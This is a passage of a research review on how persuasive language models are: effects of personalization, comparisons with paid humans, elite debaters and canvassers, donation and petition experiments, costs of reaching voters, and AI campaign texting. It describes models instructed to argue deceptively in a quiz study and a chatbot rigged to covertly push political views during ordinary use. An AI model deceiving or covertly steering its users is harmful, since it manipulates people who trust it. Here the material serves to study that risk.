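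The falsehoods may themselves persuade people, or they may be a byproduct of making many claims quickly. To test this, the team told a large Llama model to use invented information, which didn't significantly change its persuasiveness (−0.73 points, P = 0.16). This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The team got better evidence by comparing all the conditions in each experiment. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. This suggests that models persuade by making many claims, and that false claims work no better than true ones.

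The team also estimated how far opinions would move if someone combined the best model, training, instructions and use of personal data. They used a machine learning model to select the 500 conversations from the most promising combinations, without giving it the results of those conversations. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation.

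### Personalized donation appeals

Donations are a stricter test of persuasion than ratings because they cost people money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read one short social media post for each of six cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a different kind of person.

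In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, although posts for the wrong kind of person raised less. In the second, people gave a charity 13.7% of their bonus when its post was personalized, 11.1% when it was generic and 11.0% when it was meant for somebody else. The gain over the generic post was significant, but the 23% relative increase amounted to only about a quarter of a cent. The six charities also competed for the same ten cents, so a slight preference for one post could shift money between them without making anyone more generous.

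The advantage in the second experiment may not have come from GPT-4.5, because Caffier and colleagues reused its posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers. Students and graduates trained in behavioral science wrote the human posts for the first experiment. For the second, the team recruited ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful posts. Better tailoring by these writers could explain the new result, but so could chance. The 23% gain is an average over human and machine posts, and the team found no significant difference between the gains for the two kinds.

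The readers' ratings show no benefit from GPT-4.5's tailoring. In the second experiment, its personalized posts scored 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts scored 4.94. Posts tailored to the wrong audience scored 4.55, so the model did write differently for different people. Tailoring to the wrong person hurt more than tailoring to the right person helped, as with the political messages about NATO.

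### How large the effect could be

The three estimates of what personal data adds to a model's effect on opinions differ greatly in precision:

| Experiment | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debates with GPT-4 (corrected analysis) | +6.0 | −0.4 to +12.5 |
| Single messages by GPT-4 | −1.4 | −3.6 to +0.85 |
| Conversations with 19 models | +0.43 | +0.22 to +0.64 |

The average of the estimates, weighted by precision, is about 0.4 points, and the *Science* experiments contribute 99% of the weight. The other two estimates are each less than two standard errors from this average, so chance alone could explain the differences. An experiment as noisy as the debate study would need roughly 70,000 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points.

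When a model knows someone's basic demographics, politics or stated opinion, the average gain in persuasion is probably about half a point and unlikely to exceed 1 point. That is around a twentieth of the effect the *Science* team measured without personal data, and at most about an eighth. The gain varied considerably between issues in the tailored-message study. Detailed psychological profiles could add more, but the experiments that used them measured ratings and stated intentions, so their results can't set a comparable limit on how much such profiles change opinions.

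## Language models compared with human persuaders

If personal data adds only about half a point, it can't explain much of GPT-4's lead over the human debaters. Weak opposition might explain much of it, since those debaters were hurried crowd workers with no bonus for changing anyone's mind. Since then, researchers have tested language models against people with money at stake, years of practice, or both.

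### Pooling the early comparisons

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases for experiments that directly compared a language model with human persuaders. They had found 112 papers by May 2025, and seven of them, including the debate study, met their criteria. Those seven papers contained 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants. There was no clear overall difference between models and humans. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.09.

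Hölbling and colleagues attributed about 76% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true gap between model and human had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across comparisons. In another similar experiment, the model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 standard deviations less persuasive than the humans to 0.25 more persuasive. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, this range runs from 5 points less to 6 points more.

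Such variation is unsurprising because the pooled studies differed so much. Some tested versions of GPT-3 that wrote fewer than 200 words, while others tested Claude models that held conversations. The human persuasion ranged from campaign advertisements to replies typed by crowd workers. The outcomes included quiz answers, opinions, intentions and ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. Pooling such studies can show that models weren't consistently better or worse than people in the experiments that existed by then, but the average is not enough to predict how a particular model will do against a particular kind of opponent.

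The team also tested whether model, format and topic explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference when tested separately, but a formula combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation. Models did better in conversation than in single texts and better on health than on politics, and Claude 3 models did worse than GPT-4.

The formula has six coefficients and only 12 results to fit, so it may largely describe noise, as the team warned. Some of its predictions are implausible. It predicts that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4. It also predicts that Claude is slightly less persuasive than humans in conversations about quiz questions (a baseline of 0.442, minus 0.236 for Claude and 0.271 for the topic, gives −0.065), although the one study of that kind found Claude clearly more persuasive. The data also can't separate the effect of format from the effects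 of the other factors, because every GPT-3 result came from single texts and every Claude result from conversations, while GPT-4 conversed only about politics and wrote single texts only about health.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, treats the meta-analysis as the start of a trend in which models went from matching ordinary people to outperforming experts. The models have improved, but the later experiments also changed the format, the instructions and the human opponents, so the difference between the old average and the new results doesn't measure how much the models improved.

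### Persuaders paid to succeed

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with human persuaders who could earn bonuses. The team had 888 people take a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts of future events. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude or one of 354 human persuaders. For every question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer, and only the persuader knew which. Quiz takers earned bonuses for correct answers, and human persuaders earned them when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The 2025 version of the paper had a different title and listed Philipp Schoenegger first, and other researchers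 often cite the study under his name.

Because the questions had correct answers, the team could measure how much good and bad advice changed people's accuracy:

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers after truthful persuasion | Correct answers after deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Relative to taking the quiz alone, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy about one and a half times as much as the humans' did, and its deceptive arguments lowered accuracy nearly twice as much.

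The bonuses motivated the human persuaders but did not give them skill or time to prepare. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70, so the experiment still compared Claude with amateurs working in a hurry.

In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when it was deceptive, compared with people who took the same quiz alone. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, on the two question types that both quizzes shared. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when it was deceptive (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Claude because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

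The models' advantage shrank during the quiz. Claude started about 13 points above the human level and lost about 1 point per question, so it led by roughly 4 points at the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 per question, and its lead had disappeared by the end. The human persuaders were as effective on the last question as on the first.

Most of the decline came from questions on which the model argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, their later compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the figures were nearly equal (59.1% and 60.0%), which suggests that the gap wasn't just due to some people being harder to persuade in general. People probably noticed that the model was unreliable and began to discount what it told them. Repetition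 may also have contributed, since both models reused the same rhetorical patterns much more than the humans did. However, the models in this experiment gave bad advice half the time. A model that is nearly always right and deceives someone once would give them much less reason to become suspicious.

### Champions and professional canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* is the most demanding test of human skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, funded the work. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, by text with a human or an AI. The AI was one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and was told to persuade by providing information.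 Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group discussed a non-political topic with GPT-4o.

The human persuaders came from groups with very different experience:

- Random laypeople were crowd workers with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- Selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament, which the team held beforehand.
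- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by vote and averaged eight hours of paid research.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The most persuasive members of the last three groups could win up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how well they did relative to the AI. All of them lost to it:

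| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Replacing random crowd workers with elite debaters cut the AI's lead by almost half. The experiment can't show how much of this drop was due to the debaters' skill, because they also had larger rewards and more preparation.

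Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant (interval −0.5 to +2.5).

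The last two rows of the table understate how much the gap narrowed, because the 4.6 comes from all the experiments combined and the 4.1 only from the one with coaching. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it. The gap narrowed by more than the debaters improved because the AI also did slightly worse in the later experiment.

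Because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals, the team estimated an effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments. This method pulls noisy individual results towards the group average, which makes outliers harder to find. But without that adjustment, only three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, and about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. The experiments give no sign of an exceptional persuader, though one may exist.

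The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The difference was larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI, whose views could also shift further toward its position. In two of the experiments, more people dropped out after talking to a human than after talking to the AI, but the AI remained more persuasive even under the assumption about those dropouts least favorable to it.

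### Campaign advertisements and differences between models

Campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, so it also matters whether chatbots are more persuasive than ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was whether people took the persuader's side at all, so one percentage point is one person in a hundred.

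In the August experiment, chatbots arguing for lower tuition raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case. In the minimum wage experiment, participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault. Chen and colleagues instead used the result of a similar experiment, in which a video had moved 9.7% of viewers, and reweighted it to match their own participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, at 13.6 points, but only the tuition comparison was randomized.

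These results don't show that the models argued better than the person in the video. A typical participant exchanged seven turns with the chatbot and read more than 600 words from it, several times what a person can say in a minute. A fairer comparison of argument quality would have given a person the same amount of time.

Claude models were the most persuasive on average and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the least. In the November experiment, the ranking depended on the instructions:

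| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-5's estimated effect was higher than Claude's. The margins of error on these figures are wide because effects varied by issue and by direction of persuasion. The results for the minimum wage alone are more precise. On that issue, Claude's 6.0-point lead over Grok is clear, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. These comparisons are also between particular versions of the models, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

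### Speed, length and information

In the expert experiments, the elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply. The AI averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained version of the AI to the experiment with the coached debaters. They delayed its replies by around 92 seconds and kept them to an average of about 51 words. The models didn't reliably stay within a word limit, so the team adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'.

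When limited to human speed and length, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained version. Because the team randomly assigned this limit, this is strong evidence that the AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it could write in the time available. The team changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

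The researchers attribute this result to the amount of information the AI provided. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. The constraint also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, as information density had in the *Science* experiments.

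But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. An increase of 54%, or 1.6 claims, implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. If persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the team's statistical model assumes, the drop from 37 to 12 claims would account for the loss of 4.2 points, and the constrained AI's remaining advantage of 12 to 4.6 should have put it

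4.2 × ln(12/4.6) / ln(37/12) = 4.2 × 0.96 / 1.13 = 3.6 points

ahead of the debaters. The interval excludes a lead that large. Either the debaters chose better claims or they had some other strength that made up for having fewer.

The results of Chen and colleagues complicate the explanation further. They tested the instruction to provide information that had worked best in the *Science* experiments and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok but clearly hurt GPT-4.1 and nearly halved GPT-5's estimated effect. When they had a model rate the conversations, the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Suggesting concrete actions, such as signing a petition, was the best predictor, although a chatbot may well make such suggestions only to people who are already being persuaded. The two teams' findings may be compatible, because rating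 how prominent the evidence was is different from counting claims. But they suggest that telling a model to use more facts isn't a reliable way to make it more persuasive.

In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's heavier use of words like "completely" and "totally" statistically accounted for part of its advantage, but the greater length of its messages did not when they analyzed both together. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the wording would provide, because confident wording may accompany other differences that they didn't measure.

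Another possible explanation, unrelated to content, is that participants responded differently when they thought their partner was an AI. The expert experiments didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but a 294-word reply that appears at once is a strong hint that it isn't. People in the debate study who thought they were facing an AI agreed with it more. Participants rated the constrained AI as 7.5 points more humanlike, so it may have lost some of its persuasiveness because people were less willing to concede to what they took for a person.

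All of these comparisons took place in writing, which may favor the models in how much information each side can deliver, the factor that seems to matter. The debaters typed about 34 words per minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. On the telephone or in person, a human could deliver several times as much information, and a model would need about two minutes to speak 294 words. The chat software also slowed the humans by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged these limits and gave a later version of the paper the narrower title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

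People might also be more persuasive face to face, where they can build rapport, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. Every persuader in these experiments was a stranger. The team cited other research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening in video conversations did not increase persuasion. The advantage of personal contact may therefore be small, but nobody has yet tested it against a current model.

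### Real donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports earlier experiments by several of the same researchers, found that the combinations of model and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. The two effects were uncorrelated across 15 conditions. In one experiment, focusing on information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. An AI that persuades people with facts could therefore still raise less money than professional fundraisers.

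The fourth expert experiment tested this with donations to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, and this time the team told it to explain what individual donations achieve. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

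According to the June 2026 version of the paper, people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The difference was 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1), so the AI was clearly more effective. The claim that it was "nearly 3x more effective" is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence.

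Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including six that the team hadn't told it to use. The AI may have been good at all seven, or participants may have liked the conversation, since people who like a conversation tend to rate all of it favorably. The ratings therefore don't show which technique raised the money.

Linch (2026) objected in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, that the paper substantially overstates this result because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The firm's record supports the objection, since it had raised an average of about £36.50 from each donor, and people have more to think about when deciding whether to give away that much of their own money than when dividing a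 £1 bonus. The canvassers also worked by text chat in paid research sessions. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage can extend to decisions about real money, at least when the amount is trivial.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, about 5 to 10 months after most of the conversations. The changes in attitude had faded substantially, whether a human or an AI had caused them. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the team could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much of the bonus they donated.

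## From survey experiments to real-world influence

The people who argued with champion debaters and language models were taking part for pay, so nobody had to win their attention first. Outside an experiment, a message changes society only if people come across it, pay attention to it, change their minds, still hold the new opinion when it matters, and act on it. For opinions, the steps multiply:

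average change in the population = share reached × share who engage × change among those who engage × share of the change that lasts

Most of the experiments so far measured only how much opinions changed among people who engaged. Participants were paid, so nearly all of them received the messages and engaged with them, and few teams measured how much of the change remained weeks later. If a hypothetical campaign messaged half of all voters, 1% of recipients replied, the conversation moved their opinions by 10 points, and a third of that change lasted until election day, average opinion among all voters would move by 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 × 1/3, or less than 0.02 points. This calculation leaves out the effect of people repeating arguments to their friends, and the people who choose to reply may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

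### Candidate preferences in three countries

Voters have usually heard a lot about presidential candidates, so their opinions of them should be harder to change than their opinions on most policies. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested this during real campaigns. Between August and November 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two. The team ran similar experiments in 2025 before the Canadian federal election and the Polish presidential election.

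In the US, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, that is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The website Brewminate reported that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by just over 2 points. The effects in Canada and Poland averaged about 10 points. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, the chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points.

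Lin and colleagues suggested that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This fits the large effect on psychedelics, a topic most voters know less about. But the countries also differ in how polarized they are and how many parties compete, so three elections are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

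About 34% of the immediate effect in the US remained after 41 days. If that share applied to the Trump voters, 1.3 of the 3.9 points would have lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues reported a similar figure from the *Science* experiments on British policy issues, where 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter considerably more than one in the summer.

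*Nature* published the reviewers' reports along with the paper. One reviewer objected that people who willingly spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign. The reviewer also noted that the team hadn't measured behavior, such as turnout or donations, and doubted that 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter in an election full of competing messages. More experiments of the same kind can't resolve these objections, because their participants have all agreed to take part.

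Another reviewer pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had switched sides. The request was sensible, since only people who switch sides change an election result. The team added an analysis of vote switching, which satisfied the reviewer.

The longest dispute was about statistics. The team had fitted more than 40 models without correcting for the number of tests, and defended this by citing an argument that a single confirmatory hypothesis needs no correction. The reviewer replied that the team had interpreted dozens of outcomes and subgroups, some of which would not remain significant after a correction. That is a good reason to distrust a secondary result with a P value of 0.038. The reviewer also expected the correction to shrink the main effects, but such corrections make the threshold for significance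 stricter without changing the estimates. After another round of revisions, the reviewer had no remaining concerns.

The reviews also changed the paper's explanation. An early version emphasized personalized arguments, based on correlations in the US data. In the later experiments, the team told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence, which made them significantly less persuasive. In Poland, they told others to personalize much less, which made no significant difference. The personalization result agrees with the small benefit of personal data in the *Science* experiments. The evidence about facts is less clear, because the same instruction also banned rationality and critical thinking, and a reviewer found it hard to imagine what a chatbot could still meaningfully say.

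### From opinions to actions

Candidate preferences and voting intentions are still survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* instead reports an experiment in which language models asked people to sign real petitions. Researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

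Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first, people also gave the organization 8 pence more of a bonus payment, or 12 pence more when the bonus was between £2 and £4. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organization rather than switch it to another charity. When people could click up to 100 times to raise more money, they clicked 2.3 more times, a smaller effect that was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

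Conversations can change behavior, at least when the action takes a minute and people can do it immediately. It is less clear whether a change in attitude predicts a change in behavior. The effects on support for a petition and on signing it had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

These correlations are very imprecise, with 95% intervals, by the standard approximation, of about −0.5 to +0.5 for the first and −0.6 to +0.8 for the second. The eight strategies' effects on signing were also fairly similar, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. The data therefore don't rule out a substantial relationship. The correlations also compare groups of participants who got different instructions, so they can't show whether the individuals who changed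 their minds were the ones who signed.

The conversations changed attitudes and actions in largely different people, which is better evidence that the two can change separately. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Campaigners call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilization. Supporters may mainly need a prompt and a plan, which could explain why information about the issue was the least effective strategy for collecting signatures. Telling people how and when to act raised the signing rate by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

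Experiments that measure only attitudes could therefore miss a practical use of AI, getting sympathizers to act. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, and the researchers cautioned that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations without paying them.

### The cost of reaching a voter

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller distinguished receiving a message from accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They measured acceptance in survey experiments, then bought advertisements to find out what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot.

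In their main survey experiment, participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher, both in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. A second experiment with 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements also showed no advantage for the chatbot. Any difference in cost per persuaded person therefore had to come from exposure. The calculation is

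cost per persuaded person = cost per contact / lasting effect per contact

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 views on YouTube, or 5 cents per view. They assumed that an advertisement in real life has 1% of its effect in a survey, because viewers aren't paid to watch closely. The lasting effect is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points, so the cost is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per person persuaded.

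To recruit people for the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram's advertising system and got 55 conversations. With 5 cents of computing per conversation, that comes to $3.68 each. They assumed that each conversation had the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so the cost per persuaded person is 3.68 / 0.05, or $74. They also tried offering people $1 to talk and calculated the price of recruiting on Prolific:

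| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot comes out cheaper only because the team treated the two methods so differently. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners had estimated how much of an advertisement's survey effect would survive in real life. Their median estimate was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%. With the team's other numbers, advertising costs $100 per persuaded person at 1% and about $7 at 14%. Advertisements become cheaper than every version of the chatbot once slightly more than 2% of their effect survives.

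The chatbot's effect, meanwhile, was not reduced. The unpaid conversations include anyone who typed a single statement, while the typical survey participant took four turns. Counting only people who wrote at least twice raises the cost of the $1 offer from $53 to $73 per persuaded person. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that survey participants were more willing to engage than people who came from the advertisements. "Persuaded" also means that someone supports lower tuition, which does not show that their vote changed.

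Newer models narrow the cost gap between chatbots and advertisements but don't close it. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a video on the same tuition question. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times the $7 for advertisements. The real figures could be very different, but there is little basis for saying that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

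The other obstacle was persuading people at scale. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two statements. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on those who took part, the average change among everyone who saw the offer would be 0.04 percentage points. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a 5-point effect on all of them would persuade 5,500.

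### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to recruit anybody. Its owner, or someone who had tampered with it, could have it slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly gave participants one of three things:

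- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- the same chatbot without this modification
- the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Since the open conversation persuaded these same people on the same issue, the weak covert effect can't be due to an unusually resistant sample or topic.

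The obvious explanation is low exposure to the arguments. Many people could use a chatbot for two months to fix spreadsheets and plan meals without ever mentioning a particular economic policy. If a share f of the participants brought it up, and the others were unaffected, the average effect on those who did was 0.034/f. If everyone brought it up, the covert arguments had almost no effect, but if only 9% did, they were as effective as the open conversation, since 0.034/0.09 is about 0.38. The averages fit both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how many people encountered the arguments and how often.

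Even if the topic came up often, the open and covert attempts would differ in other ways. The open conversation was about the policy, whereas a covert argument had to fit into an answer to some other question. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a remark made in the second week.

The low dose is part of the result, though, if the question is how such a chatbot would affect its users. People choose what they talk about, so a chatbot that waits for an opening may wait for weeks. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion follows for the design they tested, in which the chatbot waits. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would deliver a higher dose, but its users would be more likely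 to notice the persuasion or leave.

The estimate is also too noisy to show whether the covert effect was zero or small. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would give an interval of roughly −0.05 to +0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier opinions would narrow it. Even the upper end is a third of the effect of one open conversation.

A small effect can add up when a chatbot already has many users. An average effect of 1 percentage point across all users would be more than 20 times the 0.04 points that Chen and colleagues' advertisement would have achieved among the people who saw it. With 100 million users, 1 point is a million people. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could therefore have more influence than a campaign that has to invite people to talk to one, even if the effect on each person is barely measurable.

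### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have begun to use language models, mainly in text messages. Usually a human writes the first text, and the model takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that do this. One is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to. Some of these systems try to change voters' minds, while others mostly record what voters care about.

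The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. The group Defend Our Courts and the company Convos texted more than 1.1 million voters they had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant that would answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 people replied. That is 0.9%, the same rate as for Chen and colleagues' $1 offer. If each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues assumed, the assistant won over about 500 people, too few to change the result of an election Taylor won easily.

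Other reported rates are higher, but they measure different things. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the firm Vector Political said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. These figures are consistent if a "conversation" means ten or more texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 0.3% of the people it texted.

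Most of these figures come from companies that sell the service or from their clients, and they measure engagement rather than persuasion. Nobody knows how many campaigns took part. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half that number when NPR published its report. Vendors said their clients preferred not to go public, partly to protect their methods and because they didn't know how voters would react.

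Voters' reactions could limit the response further. In the experiments in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and the UK found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade. In the UK they were also less willing to take part. The US estimate was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a virtual assistant is writing. A voter who learns this can ignore the text, while paid participants in persuasion experiments have little reason to quit.

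### Are the effects missing or undetected?

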